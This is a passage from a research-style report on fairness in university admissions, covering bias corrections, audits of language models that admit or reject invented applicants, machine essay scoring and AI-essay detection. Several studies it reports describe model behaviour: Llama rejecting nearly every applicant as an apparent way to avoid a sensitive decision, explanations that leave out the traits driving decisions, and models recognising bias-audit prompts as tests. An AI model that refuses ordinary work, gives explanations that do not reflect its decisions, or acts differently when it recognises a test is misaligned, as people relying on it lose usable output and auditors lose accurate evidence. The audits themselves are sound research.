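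- A "meta fair classifier", in which a second model adjusts the first one's predictions, reduced the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted graduation. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. That is surprising, because a fairness constraint normally narrows the choice of models, and it would be worth checking before anyone relied on it.

Gándara and Anahideh report that corrections during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. This figure can mislead on its own, because a model could reach zero by predicting that every Hispanic student would graduate. The 2% is also well below the 12% for white graduates in the uncorrected model, so the method may have overcorrected.

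Selectors' preferences don't directly affect the label "graduated", as they do "was admitted", but it has its own biases. Students' need to earn money affects who finishes, and so does the support a college offers, so the same student might graduate from one college and drop out of another. The label also takes years to collect. The people in this survey were due to leave school in 2004, but the researchers had to wait until 2012 to know who had a degree, and colleges and their students have changed since. The predictors included first-year college grades and credits earned, which universities don't have when choosing applicants, so an admissions model would have less information and would probably be less accurate.

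With this label, a loss of accuracy means the model is wrong more often about what happened to students. For a model that predicts admissions decisions, it would only mean that the model disagrees more often with the selectors.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the college uses it. If the college uses the model to offer tutoring, a Hispanic student wrongly predicted to fail gets help they did not need, and a white student wrongly predicted to graduate may miss out on help. If it uses the model for admissions, the Hispanic student loses a place. Gándara and colleagues cite earlier researchers who advised against using such models for admissions decisions at all.

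### Removing gendered words

Other researchers have corrected the text of applications. Liu, Lee and Lim (2024), in *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models*, used 870 applicant profiles from one admissions cycle at a university. Each profile contained school exam results, short personal essays and an account of leadership experience. The researchers converted these into numbers with BERT, an older language model, and trained several models to predict who received an offer.

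Liu and colleagues first measured consistency, meaning how often similar applicants get the same decision. For each applicant, they found the five most similar profiles and compared the applicant's decision with the average for those five. Human recommendations scored 56%, final offers 60%, and the two main models between 75% and 81%. The researchers conclude that models could help to standardise admissions.

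The comparison favours the models, because they decide from the same numerical summaries that determine who counts as similar. Officers may have relied on things that the summaries lose. A university that made offers to half its applicants by tossing coins would score about 50%, so the officers look hardly better than chance. Yet the models predicted around 80% of the officers' offers correctly, which they could not have done if the offers were close to random. So the five "nearest" profiles were probably not very similar in the ways that officers cared about. Decisions can also be consistent but unfair, as at St George's.

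The researchers then removed gendered language from the profiles and trained the models again.

| Model | Accuracy with original text | Accuracy with gendered words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 80.46% | 80.46% |
| Neural network | 82.76% | 84.71% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.22% | 66.67% |

Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy. The test set was a tenth of the data, or 87 profiles, so the nearest-neighbour gain is three more correct predictions. The neural network's gain may not exist. Its original accuracy of 82.76% is 72 correct predictions out of 87. No whole number out of 87 gives the second figure, 84.71%, but 72 out of 85 does. Two profiles may have dropped out of the test, or the second figure could be an average over several runs.

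The experiment also did not measure whether the models became fairer to women. The paper's "discrimination score" is the change in a model's accuracy when the words are removed, and the paper reports no separate results for men and women. If the officers had favoured one sex, hiding sex from a model should have made it slightly worse at predicting their offers. Accuracy did not fall, which could mean that the officers were fair, that the test was too small to show a loss, or that other words still revealed the applicant's sex, much as personal statements had revealed ethnicity in the Leeds trial.

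### Choosing the groups

The software that Gándara and colleagues used could compare only two groups at a time, so they combined white and Asian students into an advantaged group and Black, Hispanic and mixed-race students into a second group. This can hide large differences within each group.

Prakash and Seyam looked for such differences in their graduate computer science applications before training a model. They grouped similar applications and searched for combinations of traits with unusually high or low admission rates. They did not try a correction, but their results show how easily one could go wrong. Applicants born in China were admitted slightly more often than average, while those born in India were about 1.2 times as likely as average to be rejected. Most applicants from both countries gave their race as Asian, so a correction by race would have treated them alike.

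Applicants born in the US were admitted at about 2.5 times the average rate of around 36%, which implies that nearly nine in ten got in. The researchers suggest that many may have studied at the same university or at other well-known ones. They also describe the bias as weak, because the search gave this group a "quality" score of only 0.04. The published scores fit a formula that multiplies a group's share of applicants by the gap between its admission rate and the average. US citizens were about 9% of applicants, so even a very large gap would produce a small score. A university that corrected only the groups with high scores would overlook small groups that its selectors had treated very differently.

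In the same data, the number of applicants who did not state their race also rose by 66% between 2023 and 2024, after the Supreme Court's ruling. Reweighing by race requires knowing the race of each past applicant, and leaving out those who withheld it could introduce a new bias if they differ from the rest.

### Several universities, and several years

A correction at one university may not make the whole system fairer. Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023), in *Systemic Fairness*, distinguish the fairness of one institution's decisions from the fairness of all the institutions' combined outcome. Their simulation is about banks, but the idea carries over to admissions. Suppose two universities each recommend half of the capable applicants in groups A and B, so each would pass an audit for equal opportunity. If their mistakes about A are unrelated, 75% of its capable members get at least one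 recommendation. If both universities use software that lacks data on the schools B's applicants attended, they may overlook the same people, in which case only 50% of B's capable members get a recommendation.

Decisions also change the people they affect. In the simulation by Ray and colleagues, someone who repays a loan has a better chance the next time, and someone who defaults has a worse one. According to *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024), much of the early research on fairness ignored this and tested corrections on a fixed set of cases. The studies of Irvine's applicants, the national survey and the 870 profiles did the same.

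None of those studies ran a corrected model in a live admissions cycle. The 2021–22 experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues was live but did not test a correction. The closest trial of an algorithm meant to widen opportunity took place after admission. Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez tested an algorithm at seven US colleges as an alternative to the tests that place students in courses (*A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*). Those tests can wrongly send students to remedial classes, which cost tuition but earn no credit. The colleges could follow everyone the algorithm placed, which a university cannot do with the applicants it rejects.

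## Language models asked to admit or reject applicants

The corrections in the last section all start from a university's own records, but an LLM can judge an application without them. To find out how such a model treats different groups, researchers send it applications and compare its answers. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four models make about five million decisions on 30,000 invented applicants. The models favoured applicants from disadvantaged families, in some cases by a wide margin.

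### Building 30,000 applicants

Privacy rules make real application files hard to obtain, so the researchers built profiles from published statistics, mainly from the Common App, an application platform shared by many US colleges. Each profile began with a household income, drawn equally often from each fifth of the US income range. Richer applicants tended to have higher SAT scores (the target correlation with income was 0.4), slightly higher school grades (0.15), and more activities and awards, and they were more likely to attend private schools. Poorer applicants were more likely to be first-generation students and to qualify for an application fee waiver. The researchers added random errors to these last two traits to imitate errors in real reporting.

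Each profile gave the models nine items: grade average, SAT score, numbers of activities, leadership roles and awards, type of school, ZIP code, first-generation status and eligibility for a fee waiver. The profiles did not include the applicant's income, name, essays, letters, race or sex. For the analysis, the researchers sorted applicants into fifths by academic record (grades, scores and activities) and separately by SES (the other four items).

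The study used 60 real institutions, 20 in each of three tiers: highly selective (accepting under 15% of applicants), selective (15–30%) and moderately selective (30–50%). The instructions told the model that it sat on the admissions committee of a named institution. One version gave only the institution's tier and that tier's range of acceptance rates, and the other gave the institution's exact acceptance rate. Each model judged 10,000 profiles per institution under each version, answering only "admit" or "reject". It then judged a tenth of the cases again, writing up to five sentences of explanation before its decision.

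The models were Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2, all from 2024. With seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they are small enough for a university to run on its own computers. They are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

### Whom the models admitted

The models differed greatly in how many applicants they admitted. Each cell below shows the figure from the version without an exact acceptance rate, followed by the figure from the version with one.

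| Model | Highly selective | Selective | Moderately selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 17.6% / 3.6% | 31.7% / 5.9% | 74.2% / 33.3% |
| Mistral | 42.9% / 41.4% | 63.1% / 55.1% | 81.7% / 77.1% |
| Qwen | 11.0% / 9.0% | 15.0% / 20.1% | 39.1% / 45.9% |
| Llama | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 2.4% / 0.5% |

Mistral admitted over 40% of applicants even to universities that accept fewer than 15%. Llama rejected almost everyone, which Nghiem and colleagues suggest may be a cautious way of avoiding a sensitive decision. They left Llama out of the next step because it admitted so few applicants.

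That step was a regression that took academic record and the university's tier into account. Without an exact acceptance rate, first-generation applicants' odds of admission were 1.89 times those of others in Gemma, 5.75 times in Mistral and 10.30 times in Qwen. An odds ratio of 10.30 would raise a 5% chance of admission to about 35%. For fee waivers, the paper's text gives a range of 1.86 to 5.87, but its results table gives 1.86 to 2.25, so 5.87 is probably an error. With the exact rate, the ratios for fee waivers ranged from 1.59 to 4.15.

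Moving up one academic fifth also multiplied the odds of admission by between 2.45 and 2.94. In Qwen, being first-generation raised the odds about as much as moving up two and a half academic fifths. The models slightly favoured applicants from richer ZIP codes and private schools, however. Overall, they favoured two explicit labels of disadvantage, while subtler signs of it had little effect.

The combined effect is easiest to see among applicants in the top academic fifth. The next table shows the share of them that each model admitted to highly selective universities when it was not given an exact acceptance rate.

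| SES | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 62% | 91% | 45% |
| Second | 51% | 87% | 34% |
| Middle | 47% | 81% | 18% |
| Fourth | 42% | 78% | 13% |
| Highest fifth | 39% | 73% | 7% |

Nghiem and colleagues also reported that Qwen admitted 17% of applicants from the lowest SES fifth who were in the second-lowest academic fifth, more than twice its rate for the academically strongest applicants from the highest SES fifth.

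Whether this is bias depends on the definition. Holistic review allows credit for hardship, and a strong record from a poor background may well be stronger evidence of an applicant's ability. But 19 of the 20 highly selective universities report that they merely "consider" first-generation status (Amherst College rates it "important"), while most rate grades "very important". Qwen's decisions do not fit that policy. Real admissions offices sometimes favour first-generation applicants too, though apparently less strongly than Qwen does. Based on the figures given two sections earlier, first-generation applicants at the university studied by Lee, Harvey and colleagues had about 1.7 times the odds of other applicants of reaching the model's top pool, before adjusting for grades.

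Nghiem and colleagues compared their results with reality differently, using the share of first-generation students at 47 of the institutions. Three of the models came within about 8 to 10 percentage points of the real share on average. This is weak evidence of realism, because the real figure is the first-generation share of enrolled students, while the models' figure is the share of all the invented applicants who were both first-generation and admitted. About 39% of the profiles were first-generation, so a lottery that admitted 40% of applicants would produce a figure of about 16%, which is within the 15–25% typical of top universities.

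### When the models had to give reasons

An LLM writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes before the decision can change it. The paper plots how often this happened without printing the numbers, but the average admission rates put limits on them. Llama admitted 0.1% of applicants to selective universities without giving reasons and 20.1% when it gave them, so it must have reversed between 20.0% and 20.2% of its decisions. The same calculation gives about 7% at highly selective universities and between 38.5% and 44.1% at moderately selective ones. The ranges are wider for the other models. At highly selective universities, Qwen reversed between 12% and 34% of its decisions and Gemma between 5% and 31%.

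Gemma and Mistral became a little stricter, and Qwen became more lenient. Qwen's admission rate at highly selective universities rose from 11.4% to 23.0%, above the real rate. Except in Gemma, low-SES applicants were more likely to have a rejection changed to an admission, and high-SES applicants were more likely to have an admission changed to a rejection.

According to the paper's abstract, asking the models for reasons amplifies their preference for low-SES applicants. The regressions seem to contradict this, because most of the odds ratios for disadvantage fell.

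| Odds ratio, without reasons → with reasons | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation | 1.89 → 1.38 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 10.30 → 7.22 |
| Fee waiver | 2.25 → 3.67 | 2.04 → 1.70 | 1.86 → 2.10 |
| One academic fifth higher | 2.73 → 2.74 | 2.94 → 1.58 | 2.45 → 2.08 |

The two statements rest on different evidence. The regressions estimate how much a decision depended on each item, while the claim in the abstract is based largely on the models' written explanations. Nghiem and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label 60,000 of these explanations, and about a third cited disadvantage as making up for a weak record. The decision-only mode produced no explanations for comparison, so the labels are evidence that the models expressed the preference but not that it grew.

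Asking for reasons strengthened the preferences for applicants with a fee waiver or first-generation status relative to academic merit in most cases, even though most of the raw odds ratios fell. The raw ratios are hard to compare because they shrink towards 1 when decisions become more erratic, and in Mistral and Qwen the effect of the academic record shrank as well. Each preference can instead be expressed in academic fifths, by dividing the logarithm of its odds ratio by the logarithm of the ratio for one academic fifth. On that scale, a fee waiver was worth 0.7 to 0.8 of a fifth without reasons and 1.0 to 1.3 with them, a rise in all three models. First-generation status rose from 1.6 to 2.8 fifths in Mistral, barely changed in Qwen (2.6 to 2.7) and halved in Gemma (0.6 to 0.3).

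In some explanations, the models credited hardship and also counted its absence against the applicant, which no holistic review guideline calls for. According to the labels, they counted first-generation status in the applicant's favour in 84% of the explanations about first-generation applicants, and counted its absence against the applicant in 46% of the explanations about everyone else. One invented applicant to Amherst College had a 3.73 grade average and an SAT score of 1139, had attended a private school and had no marker of disadvantage. Llama rejected this applicant partly because the profile might show "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values".

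In this audit, asking the models for reasons stopped Llama's blanket rejections, but it did not reliably reduce the preference for either group. It also weakened the link between academic record and admission in two of the other models.

### Where the preference could come from

The audit shows the models' preference, but not whether they inherited it. One possible source is web text. Universities' websites and guides for applicants often present first-generation students as people to encourage, and a model trained on such text may learn to associate "first-generation" with acceptance. But web text also links poverty with low expectations. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), six models given counselling tasks were less likely to associate low-income students with ambitious plans after school.

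Later tuning on people's ratings is another possible explanation, because the raters may have rewarded answers that were considerate towards disadvantaged people. Comparing each model before and after this tuning would test the idea, but Nghiem and colleagues used only tuned versions.

The wording of the task could also produce much of the effect. The profile had a line reading "first-generation student status: yes", which a model may reasonably treat as a sign that the fact matters to the committee. Switching among three wordings of the instructions made little difference, but all three meant the same thing. Giving the models the exact acceptance rate changed the results more, raising Gemma's odds ratio for fee waivers from 2.25 to 4.15 and cutting Qwen's odds ratio for first-generation status from 10.30 to 6.96.

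A test from outside admissions suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one. Three large commercial models favoured the person from the poorer country. Two small models, including Llama 3.1, favoured the person from the richer country. Yet in the admissions audit, Llama 3.1 favoured a disadvantaged group, giving first-generation applicants 3.4 times the odds of admission of other applicants when it had to explain its decisions. AlDahoul and colleagues cannot tell whether size, tuning or training data explains the difference between the large and small models.

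### Asking a model to write the scoring rules

A university could also ask an LLM to write the program that scores applicants. In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on this task, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. For each of 320 subjects, they asked for a function that scores an applicant. The request listed relevant items such as grades and recommendation letters, along with the sensitive items sex, race, parents' income and parents' highest degree. A fair function would ignore the sensitive items or treat every group alike.

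Every model awarded more points to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees, and most favoured high-income families. Nghiem and colleagues found the reverse, though both studies used small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On average, 91% of the functions left out race, while 77% left out parents' degree and 64% left out parents' income. When models used race or sex, they mostly favoured Hispanic and female applicants.

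Du and colleagues combine two figures into a score from 0 to 1, which they call FairScore:

FairScore = R + E − R × E.

R is the share of functions that leave out the sensitive item. E measures how evenly the remaining functions treat the groups, and is 0 when they always favour the same one. The researchers describe GPT-4o as more balanced on income than the other models, but its R of 0.60 and FairScore of 0.62 imply an E of only about 0.05. When GPT-4o did use income, it must therefore have favoured the same income group nearly every time for any given subject. It could be balanced overall only if it favoured richer applicants in some subjects and poorer ones in others.

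The example function in the request may explain part of the result. It awarded more points for higher grades, stronger letters and more experience. A model that continued this pattern for "parents' degree" would give a PhD the most points, even if it had learned no preference for applicants with educated parents. "First-generation: yes" describes the same family circumstances but does not look like a scale on which more is better. Whatever the cause, a university that used such code would have a rule like the one at St George's, although anyone who opened the file could read the rule.

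### Newer models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a paired audit of admissions decisions by seven newer models, most from 2025. They used 1,500 invented applicants with academic records and personal statements. One LLM read a few files and proposed traits that might affect a decision, and another wrote two versions of each file that differed in the trait. The researchers then counted the applicants whose decision changed and tested whether the changes favored one version over the other.

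Four models admitted applicants with white-sounding names less often, by 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Three admitted women more often, by 2.7 to 6.0 points. These effects are much smaller than that of first-generation status in Qwen, but they would still change many admission decisions at a large university.

The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned these traits. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for unstated preferences, so they dropped any trait that was cited in a model's reasoning in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Their results are therefore little help in understanding openly stated preferences, such as those for first-generation applicants in the 2025 audit. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden preferences on the admissions task, chiefly because its reasoning mentioned demographic traits so often, even as a reason to admit.

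These findings are evidence against relying on a model's explanations to find bias. Reasoning may still reduce bias. In hiring decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points in models that reasoned first, compared with 6 to 12 points in an earlier study of the same résumés.

For models released in 2026, the closest evidence comes from hiring, lending and medical triage. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in names that suggested race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models' invitation rates for applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names differed by 0.2 percentage points. An applicant's place in the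 list mattered about as much as any demographic trait, or more.

This is encouraging, but it cannot show that the preference for disadvantaged applicants has disappeared, because the test did not vary income or parental education, and a name is a much weaker signal than a line that states the trait. When asked to say in their own words what a request was for, the models identified the openly comparative versions as checks for bias 89% of the time, so they may behave differently on real files. Results for one version of a model may also not carry over to the next. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier comparisons of student selection in which both the size and the direction of bias changed between versions.

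### What invented applicants leave out

Using invented profiles puts nobody's private file at risk, lets other researchers repeat the test, and means the designers know exactly what information the model was given. But the profiles in the 2025 audit differ from real applications in ways that affect its results.

The profiles differ from real application files most obviously in length. Each profile has only nine items, so an explicit label of disadvantage makes up a ninth of it. A real file may contain an essay, several letters and a transcript, and might mention first-generation status in one sentence of the essay or not at all. The odds ratios probably overstate how much the label would matter in a real file. But essays carry signs of family background in their subject and style, and the effect of those signs could not be tested with these profiles.

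The researchers also matched each item to income but not to the other items, so the correlation between grades and SAT scores was only 0.05, although the two are clearly related among real students. The models therefore judged many applicants with excellent grades and poor scores, or the reverse, and other considerations may be more likely to decide such mixed cases. About 41% of the profiles had a fee waiver, compared with roughly 26% of real Common App applicants, because the researchers wanted enough of them to study. This does not distort the odds ratios much, but it means that the overall admission rates do not predict what the models would do with a real pool.

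The models also judged each profile alone, with no limit on places, so Mistral could admit 43% of applicants to a university with room for 10%. A real university would have to cut that list, which might strengthen or weaken the preference. In a trial run by AlDahoul and colleagues, every model approved every request when it considered them one at a time, and differences between countries appeared only when it had to choose among them.

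The profiles also have no outcomes, because the applicants are invented. This means no one can calculate a true positive rate for these models, or find out whether the poorer applicants they favoured would have done better than their records suggested.

Researchers with access to real files can avoid some of these problems. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes an audit that used applicants' essays, letters and résumés. An LLM rewrote the gendered language to produce male, female and neutral versions of each document. This keeps the rest of the file realistic, but the rewriting can introduce errors, and family background is harder to rewrite than pronouns.

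### An audit in two modes

Nghiem and colleagues propose their procedure as a general method, the Dual-Process Audit Framework (DPAF). The name refers to the distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. An auditor first defines the task, the trait of concern and the measure of fairness, then collects decisions without reasons and again with reasons, and compares the two sets along with the explanations.

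The method's main strength is that it tests a model in more than one format. Llama would have seemed useless to an auditor who tested it only without reasons, but its admission rates matched each tier when it was tested with them. A university can therefore learn little from an audit that uses a different format from its own system. The method is also cheap and does not require access to a model's internals.

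A decision may change between the two modes, however, either because the model reasoned about the applicant or merely because the prompt was different. To separate these, an auditor needs to know how often decisions change between two wordings of the prompt that don't ask for reasons. The 2025 audit had three such wordings but gave each institution only one, so no application was judged under two prompts that differed only in wording.

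Nghiem and colleagues audit models' explanations because users will read them, while accepting that the explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision. That is a sensible reason to audit them, but the results from Arcuschin and colleagues mean that if an explanation doesn't mention a trait, an auditor should not take this as evidence that the trait had no effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran recommend safeguards that would fit easily into DPAF. They planted disparities of known size in some of their data and checked that their method detected them. They also checked that the groups they compared had equally strong applications. In one of their side tests, changing the wording seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, but the applicants with Black-sounding names in that sample had been given weaker applications.

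A paired test would be most useful. The auditor would take real or realistic files, change only first-generation status, and have the model rank all the applicants for a fixed number of places, with and without giving reasons. Universities already hold the files they need, but some staff have begun using LLMs before running such a test. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a system that scores and ranks statements of purpose for an undergraduate research programme, with people checking the results. It leaves a formal comparison of applicant groups to future work.

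## Application essays: machine scoring and AI detection

The invented applicants in the last section had no essays, which Nghiem and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. Real applicants to selective US colleges often write several. A reader or a program can learn things from an essay that its writer didn't mean to reveal, including some about family income.

### Family income in the wording

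Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, studied a random sample of about 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. Each had written four essays of up to 350 words. The researchers described the essays' content using topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur in the same essays, and sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics. They described style using a program that counts features such as commas, pronouns and long words. They then tested how well each description predicted applicants' SAT scores and self-reported household income.

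| Predictor | Variation in income explained | Variation in SAT score explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% | – |
| Essay topics | 16% | 49% |
| Essay style | 13% | 44% |
| Topics and style together | 17% | 53% |

The essays were slightly more closely related to family income than SAT scores were, though critics have called the SAT a "wealth test". Applicants from richer families wrote more about seeking answers to big questions, and those from poorer families wrote more about managing their time and attending tutoring groups. Applicants who used more commas and longer words tended to have higher SAT scores. Alvero and colleagues stress that none of these habits is better writing in itself.

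Nobody could work out one applicant's income from an essay, because 83% of the variation remains unexplained. But a weak link can matter a great deal when a university scores thousands of people the same way. Suppose an essay score had a correlation of 0.2 with income, about half the strongest link that these topics and features could produce. If the university shortlisted the top-scoring 20% of essays, it would select about 28% of applicants from the richest fifth of families and 13% of those from the poorest fifth, an impact ratio of less than 0.5.

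The study covered only what applicants submitted, so it doesn't show whether readers rewarded the habits of richer applicants. One of the researchers, Mitchell Stevens, had observed an admissions office about 20 years earlier and found that essays hardly affected final decisions. Essays may count for more now that many colleges no longer require test scores. A program trained on readers' past scores would learn to reward whichever of these habits the readers had rewarded, and topics and commas would act as proxies for income.

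### The same content in a different style

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* reports an experiment on writing style. The researchers wrote good answers to 60 questions: 20 in mathematics, 20 in programming and 20 that asked for a short argumentative essay. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and tried to keep the content the same. Two LLMs from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or style.

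Both models marked the altered essays down anyway. The table shows the average number of points lost.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Llama's penalty for informal language was also very consistent, at about two points for nearly every informal essay. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* gives an effect size of 4.25, which means the penalty varied between essays by only about 0.45 points. In mathematics and programming, where a grader can check the answer, the penalties were close to zero. The only significant exception was Qwen, which deducted 0.4 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

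No person graded the altered essays. The human scores were attached to the questions, so a human grader with the same instructions might have taken off just as much. It is also hard to rewrite an argument in slang without changing its quality, whereas a math answer such as "x = 4" stays correct in any style. Even so, the results suggest that adding a sentence to the prompt may not remove a style penalty. Whether the penalty is a bias depends on the university's policy. A college that wants to assess polished English can reasonably mark an essay down for grammar, but one that asks about an applicant's experiences and motives would be scoring something it did not ask for.

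Research on schoolchildren's essays shows no simple pattern in which groups machines favour. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news site, researchers at the testing company ETS found that ChatGPT scored Asian American students' essays lower than human raters did. An older ETS program, e-rater, had tended to inflate scores for test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English test. Huang and Wilson (2025) compared three LLMs with PEG, a traditional scoring program, on 541 essays by pupils aged about eight to ten. The LLMs produced smaller disparities than PEG for pupils still learning English, but did not eliminate them. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that models used without special training agreed only weakly with human graders and were more generous to short or underdeveloped essays. So a university cannot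 infer from another program's results how its own scorer treats a group.

### Essay readers in use

Virginia Tech's AI essay reader, described in the first section, is the best-documented one in undergraduate admissions. Each applicant submits four short answers. When two people scored each answer, a third scored it only if their scores differed by more than four points. Another person is now brought in when the gap is more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the AI reader is an LLM, and Louis Hickman, a psychologist who works on machine learning, leads the research team behind it.

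In an August 2025 COWC bulletin, the university said its team had tried options including models trained to predict historical essay scores, different prompts and different ways of fine-tuning an LLM, and that a majority vote worked best. Human and AI readers see only the question and the answer, without identifying details. Removing names prevents discrimination based on them, as happened at St George's, but an essay's topics and punctuation remain and can still reflect the applicant's background.

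Virginia Tech (2025) said its researchers had rigorously tested the model "for accuracy and fairness", but it gave no figures by group, so outsiders can't tell which definition of fairness the team used.

The two-point rule will catch many of the machine's odd scores. It is much weaker against a bias that the human reader shares, and a model trained on readers' scores is likely to pick up their biases. If both take a point and a half off an informal essay, their scores match and nobody looks again. If only the machine does, the gap is still under two points. The applicant then loses nothing if the human score stands, but three-quarters of a point if the university averages the two. A majority vote does not remove a shared bias, because it evens out random errors but preserves any error that most of the votes have in common.

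Virginia Tech could test for this with little extra work. It has years of essays that two people scored independently, so it could check whether, for some groups, the machine's scores differ from a person's by more than two people's scores differ from each other. It could also send a random sample of essays to a second person even when the machine and the first reader agree. The university expects the system to save at least 8,000 hours of reading a year, according to Gecker, and 5,000 extra readings at two minutes each would take about 170 hours.

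An earlier research project did look at demographic groups. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, admissions officers rated 150-word essays from 2008 and 2009 applications for seven personal qualities, including motivation and willingness to help others, and researchers trained AI models on the ratings. The researchers reported in 2023 that the models reproduced human ratings across these groups. This is some evidence that the models did not add bias of their own, but it does not rule out bias in the ratings they learned from.

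Other universities use software on essays in narrower ways. After the complaints about its checks on grammar and style, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill said on its website that AI provides "data points" about essays and transcripts, while trained people evaluate every application. Writing style can correlate with income, as the University of California essays showed, so the risk of bias depends largely on how those people use the scores. The California Institute of Technology began using AI in autumn 2025 to check that applicants understand the research projects they submit. A chatbot interviews each applicant on video, and faculty review the recording. This tests authorship through knowledge of the work, which is harder to fake than a writing style.

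### AI-written essays at one master's programme

Applicants now use AI too, and universities have to decide how to judge the essays that result. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel had access to all 7,462 applications made to a large US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays and signed a statement that they had not received prohibited help. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

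The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector that classifies a text as human, AI or a mixture and gives a confidence level. They counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it as AI with high confidence. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so almost any flag in the first three years must be an error.

| Year | Applicants with at least one flagged essay | Essays flagged |
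|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 29.4% |

In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Younger applicants used AI more, but use had little to do with test scores or undergraduate subject. The true figures are probably higher, because the strict definition used here leaves out essays written partly with AI, which the programme also banned. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of detector. A looser definition, which includes mixed texts and low-confidence results, raises the 2025 figure to 75.6%. It also raises the error rate, wrongly flagging between 4.7% and 6.8% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT.

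### Calibrating a machine's scores to human ones

To find out whether AI improved the essays, Isley and colleagues scored every essay. They first had an LLM grade each one from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, using concrete rules. For instance, an essay with no more than one surface error got 5 for grammar. To decide how much each quality should count, they asked five of the programme's admissions officers to rate a sample of 100 essays on a six-point scale, from much weaker to much stronger than usual. Four officers rated all 100 and one rated 60, for a total of 460 ratings.

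A regression then found the weights that best turned the LLM's seven grades into the officers' ratings, while allowing for some officers being stricter than others. The researchers left out 22 ratings by officers who thought an essay was very likely AI-written, because that suspicion lowered the score. Apart from a constant, the result was

quality = 0.48 × answering the question + 0.23 × voice + 0.21 × public service + 0.21 × grammar + 0.21 × style + 0.11 × clarity + 0.06 × leadership.

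An essay that goes from 2 to 4 on both grammar and style gains about 0.8 points on the officers' six-point scale, more than it would gain by scoring one point higher on answering the question. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings. That figure is a little too high because the researchers calculated it on the same 100 essays they used to set the weights, the only ones with officers' ratings. The weights are also uncertain, and the one for answering the question could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.94.

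Calibration of this kind makes a machine's scores resemble the judgement of one admissions office, which is useful for research on that office. But a university that used the scores to choose applicants would also inherit any excess credit those admissions officers gave to polished English.

By this measure, essays improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025, international applicants had gained about twice as much in these areas as domestic applicants, and the gains remained after the researchers accounted for changes in who applied. Substance improved less, and part of that improvement began before 2022. For many international applicants, AI apparently removed much of the penalty that readers and scoring programs attach to non-native writing.

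### The price of sounding like AI

Better essays did not get more of these applicants admitted. In 2023 and 2024, the chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each essay that GPTZero flagged. Most of that gap reflects other differences between applicants. To adjust for them, Isley and colleagues trained models to predict, from about 400 facts in each file, how many essays GPTZero would flag and whether the programme would admit the applicant. Applicants with more flagged essays than predicted got in less often than predicted, by 1.5 points per extra flagged essay. The average AI user had 2.32 flagged essays, which amounts to a gap of about 3.5 points.

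When the researchers also held essay quality constant, the penalty rose from 1.5 to 2.6 points per essay, or about six points for the average AI user. The 1.5 is the net effect of AI making an essay better but also making it sound like AI, while the 2.6 estimates the penalty between two equally good essays. The first is the safer estimate, because quality is partly a result of using AI, and adjusting for a result can distort a comparison. Neither estimate rules out a hidden cause. For example, people who hand their essays to a chatbot may also have prepared less well for an interview with a referee, in ways that 400 facts do not capture. A second detector, Pangram, gave similar penalties. The researchers did not analyse admissions in 2025, because the programme had seen their results and overhauled its process.

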